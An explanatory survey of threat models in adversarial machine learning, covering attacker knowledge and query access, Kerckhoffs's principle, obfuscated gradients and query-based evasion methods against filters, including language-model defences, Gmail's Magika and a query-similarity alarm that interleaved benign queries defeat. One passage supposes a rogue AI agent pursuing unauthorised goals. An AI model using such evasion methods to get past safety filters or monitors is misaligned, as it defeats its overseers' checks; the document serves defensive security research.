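# Attacker access assumptions in adaptive-attack research and how far they hold for real infrastructure

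## How researchers describe what an attacker has

A machine-learning defence is a trained model that sorts inputs into allowed and blocked. Spam filters, malware scanners and many of the filters that companies put around language models work this way. An evasion attack changes an input that the model should block until the model allows it. Researchers have published many successful evasion attacks, and the result of each study depends heavily on what the researchers assume the attacker knows, what the attacker sees and how often the attacker may try.

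Suppose a company trains a model to filter out malicious files. The model reads a file x and gives it a score s(x) between 0 and 1, with higher scores for files that look more like malware. The filter blocks any file that scores 0.5 or more. The company runs the filter on every file that enters its own network, including the CVs that strangers upload to its jobs page, and also sells it to other firms as a cloud service. An attacker has malware that scores 0.97 and wants a version that does the same damage but scores below 0.5.

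Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) define the attack formally in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The attacker adds a change ε to an input x that the model labels correctly, and succeeds if the new input x′ = x + ε keeps its true label but the model mislabels it. Much of the research is about images, where ε usually has to be so small that a person would not notice it. Files have no such limit. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that a malware sample with 1,000 altered bytes is still valid if it still does something malicious.

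### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test the file filter is to run a collection of known malware through it and measure the share of files that get past, called the attack success rate. This is static testing, because the tester chose the attacks without looking at the defence. ("Static" has a different meaning in "static defence", which is a defence that does not change during an attack.) But a real attacker whose file is blocked will probably change it and try again. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces.

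In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models using adapted attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers gave themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break.

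Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 malware contest that is closer to the file filter. Contestants first submitted detectors. Other contestants then received 50 malware samples and could query the detectors, which returned the probability that a file was malicious. The winning detector, which included a layer to counter repeated querying, stopped 77% of the submitted malware. The winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by repackaging the files in a simple, already known way. The 77% is an average over all attackers, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would do against the best of them.

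None of those attackers had the detectors' internals, but their attacks were still adaptive. An attacker can tune an attack by watching the detector's answers, without full knowledge of how it works. Some researchers overlook this. *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, describes an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence and adds that this is "often called adaptive attack".

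### Why "white-box" and "black-box" are not enough

Security researchers state their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. Many papers reduce most of this to one word. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the target, a "black-box" attacker knows nothing about it, and a "grey-box" attacker has partial knowledge.

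Terms such as "black-box" do not have fixed meanings. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who receives the probability of every class. In *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware evasion, the "black-box" attacker receives only the word benign or malicious. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) gives its "black-box" attacker labels and some data similar to the target's training data, and uses "blind" for an attacker who has the data but cannot query the target. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "grey-box" attacker matches the "white-box" attacker of another. They recommend that researchers drop the "box" terms and state what the attacker knows about each component and exactly what output the attacker receives.

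The words also run together four things that can vary separately:

- knowledge of the design
- feedback from each query, a query being one input submitted to the defended system
- the number of attempts
- the consequences of being noticed

An attacker with a complete copy of the model has all four advantages in full: they know the design, can calculate anything they like from the copy, can try as often as their computer allows, and are not being watched. An attacker who has to use the live system may have some of these advantages without the others.

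An attacker's knowledge of the design may cover the training data, the features (the properties of a file that the model looks at), the algorithm, or the parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training). The attacker in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) knows roughly which website features the detector uses but has no access to its parameters, training data, scores or gradients. However, the study calculates the cheapest possible evasion by exact search, which in effect gives this attacker as many tries as the search needs. It acknowledges that an attacker with few queries might never find that evasion.

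The model is usually one part of a larger system, so an attacker who knows the model perfectly but knows nothing about the steps before it has only limited knowledge of the system.

Feedback is where the access levels belong, and they need exact definitions. Black-box access means that the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, without seeing the model's internals. For the file filter:

- White-box access is full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. The attacker can calculate s(x) for any file, and also the gradient of s, which shows which changes to the file should lower the score fastest.
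- Score access is black-box access in which each answer includes a confidence score or probability, here s(x).
- Decision-only access is black-box access in which each answer is only a label. The attacker learns whether s(x) is at least 0.5 and nothing more.

Suppose changing a few bytes of a file lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.80. An attacker with score access sees the progress and keeps the change. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only that the file is still blocked, and so cannot tell a useful change from a useless one until a file gets close to the threshold.

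*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by their assumptions. It divides score access further, into systems that return scores for all classes and systems that return only the top few. This makes no difference for a filter with two outcomes and true probabilities, since one probability gives you the other. The scheme also includes attackers who get no answer before the final attempt, as does anyone attacking a system that gives no visible reply.

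Money often limits how many queries an attacker can make. Ilyas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that a million queries to one commercial image detector would cost about $2,400. A rate limit, which caps the number of queries a system accepts from one source in a given time, can also restrict an attacker. Researchers represent these limits with a query budget, the largest number of queries an attacker may make before the attack counts as failed. Some papers set no budget. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), query access is "unrestricted in principle", and the attacker merely prefers to make fewer queries because more queries raise the cost and the risk of detection.

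Counting queries can mislead too. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest to evade seven phishing detectors. Contestants knew only that the detectors read web pages, but they could submit as many queries as they liked, and each query returned a probability. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, with 320 queries, had two people and finished on day 42, while one person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The comparison is rough because the winners deliberately waited to see what others would do. Still, it seems likely that the winners used expert labour to keep their query count low, and the team with 9,982 queries probably automated most of its work.

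Most attack research has counted every query equally, whether or not the defence flags it as malicious. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is wrong for security systems. An unflagged file has almost no consequences for its sender, but a flagged one can get the sender throttled or the account suspended. Flagging depends on how the defence classifies the file, so a harmless file can be flagged, while a successful attack by definition is not. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of evasion research, adds block lists and human intervention to the possible consequences.

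Two cases show that an attacker can have a lot of one of the four and little of another. An engineer who helped build the file filter has since left the company. She knows the architecture, the features and the threshold, but not the current parameters, because the company retrains the model every week. She wants to get one file to one person, and she has only one attempt because the security team will look for the sender if the filter catches it. With the current parameters, she could rehearse on a copy as often as she liked, but she would still get only one live attempt.

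An attacker might buy a device with the filter sealed inside a secure enclave, hardware that runs a program while keeping it encrypted. Suya and colleagues give this as the most concrete case of unlimited black-box queries. The attacker knows nothing about the filter's design but can run a million files through it at home without being billed or noticed.

### Four attackers on one filter

The table places four people on the four dimensions. The entries describe the invented company, and another company could arrange things differently.

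| Attacker | Knowledge of the design | Feedback from each query | Number of attempts | If noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with the model | Complete, including parameters | Score and gradient (white-box access) | Unlimited, on a private copy | Nothing happens |
| Paying customer | Product documentation | Score (score access) | As many as the contract allows and the customer can pay for | The company closes the account |
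| Anonymous outsider | Whatever the company publishes | Accepted or rejected (decision-only access) | Perhaps a handful before the jobs page blocks the source | The company blocks the address and keeps the file |
| Employee | Design documents and rules, no parameters | Accepted or rejected (decision-only access) | Many in principle, all under the employee's own name | Investigation, dismissal, possibly prosecution |

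Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues gained white-box access to a component of a live system, Gmail. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type so that it can send the attachment to the right specialised malware scanner. Google had released Magika as open source, and the researchers guessed that Gmail ran the same version. They sent a few samples through Gmail and confirmed that it used exactly the same parameters. By changing 13 bytes of a malware sample, they could fool Magika in 90% of cases. They then helped Google deploy a stronger version, against which a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

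So white-box access to a production system does occur. The 90% figure applies to fooling Magika, while the study offers a proof of concept for the whole pipeline. The researchers, who were mostly at Google, had Gmail's permission in advance, so they would have faced no consequences if they were noticed. A criminal could have downloaded the same model, but would have had to make the live attempts without permission.

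The customer's row depends on how the company delivers the product. A cloud service returns scores without giving the customer the model. If the company instead installs the model on the customer's machines, the customer may move up to the researcher's row. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, notes that a model on clients' devices gives malicious clients white-box access.

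The employee is the hardest of the four attackers to describe with terms like white-box and black-box. He knows far more than the customer but gets worse feedback and has much more to lose. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data, putting employees and clients in one group and third parties in another. This grouping is sensible for a questionnaire, but for the file filter it would hide most of the differences between the employee and the customer.

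The survey by Grosse and colleagues is some of the best evidence on how the assumptions compare with practice. Companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or give no access at all. All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible somewhere, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker. For black-box evasion, it mainly assumed too many queries. The respondents came through social media, personal contacts and online communities, so they may not represent industry as a whole. The literature review by Apruzzese and colleagues supports this conclusion. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only about 20% included experiments on real systems, and most of the papers that proposed defences assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge.

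How well published results apply to a real system depends on whether the attackers they describe resemble the ones it would meet. If the results mostly describe the researcher and a company mostly meets the outsider, a 90% success rate in a paper may be a poor guide to the company's own risk. It is a much better guide if outsiders can easily gain something close to the researcher's knowledge and access. The same question applies to a rogue AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators have not authorised and acts on other systems to do so. Such an agent might know what an employee knows, or no more than a stranger reading the company's jobs page.

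## Kerckhoffs's principle and the reasons for assuming full knowledge

Researchers who assume the attacker has full knowledge of a defence often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography. It comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article in a French military journal about how army commanders should encrypt their messages.

Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. It has to be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to operate, and be easy to use. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The remaining requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant secrecy of the system's material parts, such as tables, code dictionaries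 and machines, and he explicitly excluded the key.

His reason was practical. The French army used a code dictionary, a book that replaces words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters. If many officers held copies, the enemy could capture one in any battle, even if no officer was a traitor, so in effect only commanders-in-chief could use it. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could even copy.

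Claude Shannon made the idea a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In his model, a cipher is a set of transformations T₁, …, Tₘ, and the key selects the transformation Tᵢ that turns the message M into the coded text E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning all the transformations and the probability that the sender picks each one, but not which one the sender picked. If there is only one possible key, the enemy knows as much as the intended reader, so the system has no secrecy.

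Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because the enemy will probably work out any system eventually. He expected readers to object that a real codebreaker often does not know the system, and answered that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three ciphers the sender used, the choice of cipher is one more thing to guess. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry by Petitcolas, lists "Shannon's maxim" as another name for the principle.

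### Knowing the design and knowing the key

People cite Kerckhoffs in support of three different claims:

- Security should not depend on keeping the design secret.
- The attacker does know the design.
- The attacker knows the key too.

Kerckhoffs argued that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. This is advice to designers, which can be good even if no enemy ever sees the design, and it does not oblige anyone to publish. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the design and defended this as a long-run forecast. Neither assumed that the enemy knows the key, and their systems would have been useless if he did.

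Machine-learning papers sometimes use Kerckhoffs's advice about design to justify assuming an attacker who knows everything. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) studies classifiers that detect the domain names malware generates to contact its operators. It cites Kerckhoffs to argue that these classifiers should be secure even if the attacker knows the system, and therefore assumes that the attacker has all the weights and parameters. This follows only if the parameters are part of the design. If they are more like a key, the paper assumes much more than Kerckhoffs did and needs another reason.

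Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) are more careful in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They say it is unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. But they allow the defender to hold back a small amount of information if there is good reason to think it will stay secret.

### The case for white-box testing

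Researchers assume the attacker knows everything partly because secrets leak. Many people handle a design over several years, and the engineer who left the file-filter company took the architecture, features and threshold with her. A misconfigured server can also expose the parameters. Kerckhoffs rejected the argument that a military secret has to last only a few hours, since orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who works out the key can read every other message that uses it. Similarly, someone who gets one malicious file past a filter can probably reuse the method until the company changes the model.

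Still, leaks give more reason to assume that attackers know the design than that they have the current parameters. The engineer's knowledge of the architecture could stay useful for years, but any copy she had made of the parameters would have been out of date within a week.

White-box testing also promises to cover many attackers with one test. Anything an outsider can do by querying the live model, someone with a complete copy can do to the copy. Write B for the set of attacks available with black-box access and W for the set available with white-box access. Since B is contained in W,

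best success rate in B ≤ best success rate in W.

If the best white-box attack gets 5% of malicious files past a filter, no black-box attack can do better. Carlini and colleagues make the same point and add that a defense that is robust against black-box attackers may not be robust against white-box ones.

They also think searching for the worst case can find failures that ordinary testing would miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker looking for that input might find it much sooner.

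*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that white-box testing became the most common kind because it allows the strongest attacks, and that open-source releases made it possible. Convenience probably also played a part, because a researcher can download a published defence and attack it on their own machine, but needs a company's cooperation to do the same to a commercial filter.

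The inequality is about the best possible attacks, but a tester knows only the results of the attacks they tried. If those attacks are weak, a bad defence can look good, as happened with a group of defences in 2018.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. All nine were said to work against white-box attackers, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. The usual white-box attack changes the image in many small steps and uses the gradient to choose each step. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless for this, an effect the paper calls "obfuscated gradients".

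Suppose the company changes its file filter to round every measurement of a file to the nearest whole number before passing it to the model. A tiny change to a measurement now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the attack gets stuck. Files that the model misclassifies still exist, though, and the attacker has only lost the usual way of finding them.

The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when calculating the score but ignoring it for the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f is the model, then g(x) ≈ x, so the gradient of f at g(x) is a decent substitute for the missing gradient of f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick. Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, which made any single gradient unreliable, so they averaged the gradient over many random changes. In a few defences, the gradient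 passed through a long chain of calculations and became too small or too large to use, so they rewrote the problem to avoid the chain.

The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under attack, four of the defended models classified 0% of images correctly, and the other three classified 5%, 9% and 55% correctly. The other two defences, which did not obfuscate gradients, both used adversarial training (training a model on attack examples) and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. The datasets and the permitted changes differed, so these figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

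This is strong evidence that weak attacks make bad defences look good, but a less clear argument for assuming full knowledge. All the papers had already assumed a white-box attacker, and their tests failed because they lacked adaptive attacks, which are designed to suit the defence. Full knowledge helped the three researchers see why the standard attacks were failing and design replacements, though an attacker can sometimes recover a hidden gradient by querying the model.

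*Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, the abstract of a talk by Eykholt, even claims that defences designed against white-box attackers usually fail against black-box ones. This is consistent with the inequality, because it only means that the white-box attacks in those tests were not the best ones available. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks doing better than white-box attacks as a warning sign that the defence is probably obfuscating gradients. Another warning sign is an attack that still fails sometimes when there is no limit on how much it can change the image.

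### What could serve as the key

If the design is public and the key is secret, some part of a classifier has to serve as the key. According to Carlini and colleagues, a defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A key also has to be hard to guess. The table applies these three tests to four candidates. The answers are rough because they depend on the system.

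| Candidate | Hard to guess? | Easy to replace after a leak? | Hidden while the system answers queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The exact values are, but a similar model may be good enough | By retraining, which costs money | Partly, since the answers help an attacker build an imitation |
| Training data | Only if the data are private | No, because collecting new data is slow | Partly |
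| Secret prompt | The wording is, but the general meaning often is not | Yes, by editing the text | Poorly, since the prompt affects the answers |
| Randomness at run time | Yes, if there are enough possible values | Yes, automatically | Yes, if each query gets a new random value |

The parameters most resemble a key, because there are too many of them to guess, but an attacker can sometimes do without them. A nearly correct key to a modern cipher is useless, whereas an attack developed on a stand-in model with completely different parameters can still work on the target. Researchers call the stand-in a "surrogate model" and the attack's success on the target "transfer".

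Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how well attacks transfer between image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, undefended models got about 6% of unaltered images wrong. Their average error rose to 77% when attackers prepared the images on other undefended models, used as surrogates. The error of defended models rose only from 12% to 15% if the surrogate was undefended, and to 21% if it was a typical defended model. So retraining a model after a leak may protect it much less than changing a leaked key would, especially if the model is undefended.

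A secret prompt is the set of instructions that a company gives a language model before the user's text. The company can rewrite it in minutes. However, its purpose is to change the model's behavior, which users can see. Someone who notices that a chatbot refuses to discuss a competitor's products does not need the exact wording of the instruction.

Run-time randomness does best in the table, as long as the defender draws new random numbers for each output. Carlini and colleagues describe a defender who adds the same random numbers to every output. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can find those numbers by subtraction. Drawing new numbers each time prevents this, even if the attacker knows their probabilities, as Shannon's enemy does.

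But a secret can meet all three conditions and still protect very little. When Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences, they knew only the probabilities of the random values, and averaging over those values was enough. I think this is because a classifier has to give an honest input the right label almost every time, whatever the random value, whereas different cipher keys can turn one message into completely different texts. The random versions of the model therefore mostly give the same labels, and the attacker can target what they have in common. The attacker can also retry. If a file has a 5% chance of getting past a randomised filter on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of getting past at least once in 20 attempts.

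Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier defence with a public algorithm and a secret key. They assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the data and sees the output for every input, which is close to Kerckhoffs's assumption. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a key before classifying it, and replaces the key by retraining. It claims that nobody can extract the key, but it assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. Anyone who can query a deployed filter sees that output, so the claim doesn't cover the hardest case.

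None of these candidates works as well as a cryptographic key, which is a better reason to give the attacker the parameters than Kerckhoffs's authority. Hiding the parameters may still help, since an imitation of the model may be expensive to build and attacks developed on it may transfer badly to the original.

### Objections to white-box testing

A defence that fails against a white-box attacker may still hold against weaker, black-box attackers. Eykholt thinks researchers should evaluate defences against black-box attackers instead.

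Defenders of white-box testing can reply that a successful attack proves that harmful inputs exist, so the company is now relying on attackers not to find them. They can add that nobody has to claim robustness against every attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, and say that researchers who claim to have broken a defence must stay within its stated threat model. A company could claim only that an outsider with 100 queries will fail, and test that claim.

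These replies seem good, but they do not make a white-box result an estimate of how often outsiders succeed. The narrower claim also needs retesting whenever attackers find better methods or get better access.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* objects that researchers test a model alone when real attackers face a whole system. Its main example is an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 on a model that looks for suspicious requests in a hospital's patient records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the model, though a hospital would probably give that access only to its IT staff. The attacker also needs the log of who opened which records. With only part of the log, the success rate fell from 77% to 70% for the record the attacker wanted, and from 100% to 25% for the extra requests meant to disguise it. Thirty per cent of a week's log is nearly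 25,000 requests, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 of them. IT staff could see far more of the log, but they could also bypass the model completely.

The paper then adds a simple alarm to an image classifier. The alarm compares each new query with the previous 50 and goes off if the new query is too similar to any of them. Without the alarm, both a white-box and a black-box attack succeeded in all 100 trials. With the alarm, on a model with adversarial training, the white-box attack succeeded undetected in 7 of 100 trials and the black-box attack in 13.

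However, the attacker can adapt to the alarm as well. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* tests this by mixing ordinary images in with the attack. With 35 rounds of ordinary queries between attack rounds, the white-box attack succeeded in 25 trials, and with longer gaps it almost always succeeded. The attacker has to make these additional queries and guess how far back the alarm's memory goes. But the length of that memory is a design detail, so under Kerckhoffs's principle the defender should assume the attacker knows it.

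The white-box half of this experiment is also odd, because the attacker has the parameters but does all the searching on the monitored system. Someone with a private copy would search on their own machine and submit only the finished image, so there would be no series of similar queries to detect. The paper itself says an attacker could use harmless queries to train an imitation of the model and attack that offline. So I think the objection is right about attackers who have to experiment on the live system and mostly wrong about those who can experiment elsewhere.

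### When hiding a defence helps

A company can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep some details secret. Fenaux and colleagues tried to measure the value of hiding whether a model has any defence. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the others as targets. On average, attacks worked best when the surrogate matched the target, with a defended surrogate used against a defended model and an undefended one against an undefended model. Knowing whether the company's model is defended therefore helps an attacker choose a surrogate.

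They then treated this as a game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the target gets wrong, which the defender wants to keep low. If the defender hides the choice, both sides choose at the same time (a Nash game). If the defender is transparent, the attacker chooses second (a Stackelberg game). For one attack, VNI-FGSM, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the payoffs were:

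| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A transparent defender should use the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%. A secretive defender can do slightly better by sometimes using the undefended model, because a defended surrogate is less effective against that model. Let q be the probability that the defender uses the undefended model. The expected error, in percent, is 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) if the attacker uses a defended one. The two are equal when q is about 0.215, and the error is then 36.07% with either surrogate, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than for the transparent defender.

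Concealment helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. In these cases the attacker did better by matching the defender's choice and the defender by avoiding a match, so both had a reason to be unpredictable. In the other seven, at least one side had a choice that was best whatever the other did, and secrecy made no difference. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, concealment helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

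Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can do non-trivial damage to security. That conclusion seems too strong for effects of about one point or less, although the game covers only one small secret. The game does not measure the value of hiding how a defence works, which other researchers have tested on a language-model defence.

The transparent defender in this game also has to commit to a single model. A defender could instead announce that it uses the undefended model 21.5% of the time and hide only which model is running now. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, announcing the best probabilities does not hurt the defender, so it would still get the 36.07%. Like Shannon's enemy, the attacker would know the options and their probabilities but not the choice. The 0.34-point gain therefore comes from keeping a very small key secret, the current choice of model, and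 does not require hiding the design. The defender would probably have to choose again often, because a few test images might be enough to show which model is running.

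## What gradients, scores and yes-or-no answers are worth to an attacker

An attacker without a model's parameters has to learn about the model by querying it. The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the answers contain. Researchers have measured this effect mostly on image classifiers, because an attacker can change an image by tiny amounts in any direction.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and an attacker wants it to label a photograph of skiers "dog". The photograph has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so the model receives 268,203 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.05, which keeps the skiers recognisable. This attack is targeted because it aims for one particular wrong label. In an untargeted attack, any of the 999 wrong labels will do, which makes it easier. The company's file filter has only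 two labels, so the two kinds of attack are the same for malware.

### With gradients

The attacker chooses a loss, a number that goes down as the model's probability for "dog" goes up. With white-box access, they run the photograph forwards through the model to get the loss, then run one backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training. The backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the photograph's 268,203 numbers at once.

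The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every number by the full 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent, the usual attack in many small steps, generally works better because it recalculates the slopes after each step:

xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ − η · sign(gₜ))

Here xₜ is the image after step t, gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the previous image, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. Π is the projection, which moves any value that is more than 0.05 from its original back to that limit. If a colour value starts at 0.40, its slope is positive and η is 0.01, the first step lowers it to 0.39. After five such steps it reaches 0.35 and can go no lower.

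### With scores

An attacker with score access cannot run a backward pass, but they can measure slopes by raising one colour value slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the two probabilities for "dog". Doing this for every value would take 536,406 queries for a single step.

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values at once with random noise. Their method, natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient of the "dog" probability P as

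g ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ P(x + σδᵢ)

where the sum runs over n queries. Each δᵢ is a noise image with one random number for every colour value, and σ makes the noise very faint. They used σ = 0.001 and n = 50. Half of the noise images are the negatives of the other half, so the queries come in pairs.

Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.0312 when the attacker adds a certain noise image and 0.0308 when they subtract it. Adding the noise raises the probability slightly, so that noise gets a small positive weight in the sum. Noise that lowers the probability gets a negative weight. The attacker then uses the sum in the projected gradient descent update, with a plus sign instead of a minus because the aim is now to raise a probability.

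The estimate is very rough. Twenty-five pairs of queries explore 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. The attack still works because the random errors partly cancel over many steps while the small correct part adds up. The attacker also doesn't need the whole gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which getting the right sign for the largest 20–30% of slopes was enough for success rates above 70%.

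Some systems return only the top class and its score. For the photograph of skiers, the answer contains no score for "dog", so the attacker can't measure how changes to the image affect that score. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog and turning it into the skiers. The attacker moves the colour values closer to those of the skiers photograph for as long as "dog" stays the top class, then uses estimated gradients to raise the "dog" probability again, and repeats. The permitted distance from the skiers photograph starts at 0.5, and the attack ends when it reaches 0.05.

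### With labels only

Noise this faint almost never changes the label, so an attacker with decision-only access usually gets the same answer to all 50 queries and learns nothing about the slope.

Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a measure of how easily the label changes. The attacker makes 50 copies of the current image, adds a different faint noise to each, and counts how many the model still labels "dog":

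Ŝ(x) = (1/m) · Σ R(x + μδⱼ)

Here m is the number of copies and μ is the strength of the noise. If the attacker sees only the top label, R is in effect 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else. If the system lists several labels in order, R rises as "dog" gets closer to the top. An image that keeps its label in 49 of 50 copies is probably well inside the "dog" region, and one that keeps it in 27 is close to the edge. The attacker treats the share of copies that keep the label as a score and continues as if the system had returned the top class and its score.

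The substitute is expensive. Each value of Ŝ takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate needs 50 values, so one step takes 2,500 queries.

### The 2018 results in time and money

Ilyas and colleagues tested these attacks on Inception-v3, a classifier that labels 78% of ordinary photographs correctly. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. The label-only attack was tested on only 100, so its success rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Each attack ran until it succeeded or reached an unrealistically high query cap, which was a million for the attack with all scores.

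| What each answer contains | Success rate | Median queries | Time at 1,000 queries a day | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | 12 days | $28 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 days | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 7.4 years | $6,480 |

The times and costs are for one altered photograph. The price is the 2018 one from earlier, ignoring the free allowance of 2,500 predictions.

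Removing all scores except the top one increased the number of queries about fourfold. Removing that last score multiplied the number by another 54, and the 50 noisy copies explain nearly all of this increase. Dividing each median by the queries needed per step gives about 1,000 steps for both the top-score and label-only attacks, though this is approximate because the attacks also make some queries between steps. The 2.7 million queries are therefore mostly due to an inefficient way of turning labels into scores, and a better method could need far fewer.

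Ilyas and colleagues do not report how much computation a white-box attack would need, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When the attacker could see the score for every class, the median attack took about 231 steps of 50 queries each. An attacker with exact gradients would probably need fewer steps, so 231 backward passes is probably an overestimate. A modern graphics card can do that many in seconds, and the attacker makes no queries until they submit the finished image.

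The time also depends on whether a provider limits the query rate. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, note that some accelerated systems classify more than 1,000 images per second. At 1,000 per second, 2.7 million queries take 45 minutes. An attacker who owns a device with the model sealed inside could carry out the attack without scores if the device is fast enough, but someone allowed 1,000 queries a day on a cloud service could not.

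Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They did not know its full list of classes. The service returned a varying number of labels, each with a "confidence score" that did not seem to be a probability. They started from a photograph of a dog and used the top-score method to produce a picture that looked like skiers. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, and its other labels included "snow" and "winter". The attack allowed changes of up to 0.1 per colour value, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The result is good evidence that a targeted attack on a commercial service was possible in 2018, but they give no success rate or query count, so it provides little evidence of the effort required.

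### How later attacks cut the count

Later label-only attacks found a cheaper way to use labels. Think of the original photograph as a point, with every possible pattern of changes as a direction leading away from it. If the attacker goes far enough in some direction, the label changes. The attack looks for the direction in which this happens soonest:

f(θ) = the smallest distance λ at which x + λθ gets a wrong label

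where θ is a direction of length 1. The attacker can find f(θ) by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth of its original length. They then tilt the direction slightly and test one image at the old distance. If the model now gives a wrong label, the tilt has brought the boundary closer. This takes only one query, whereas the 2018 method needed 50 to get one value of its substitute score. An attack called Sign-OPT typically tests 200 tilts and adds them up, with a plus for each tilt that helped and a minus for each that did not, to estimate the best way to turn.

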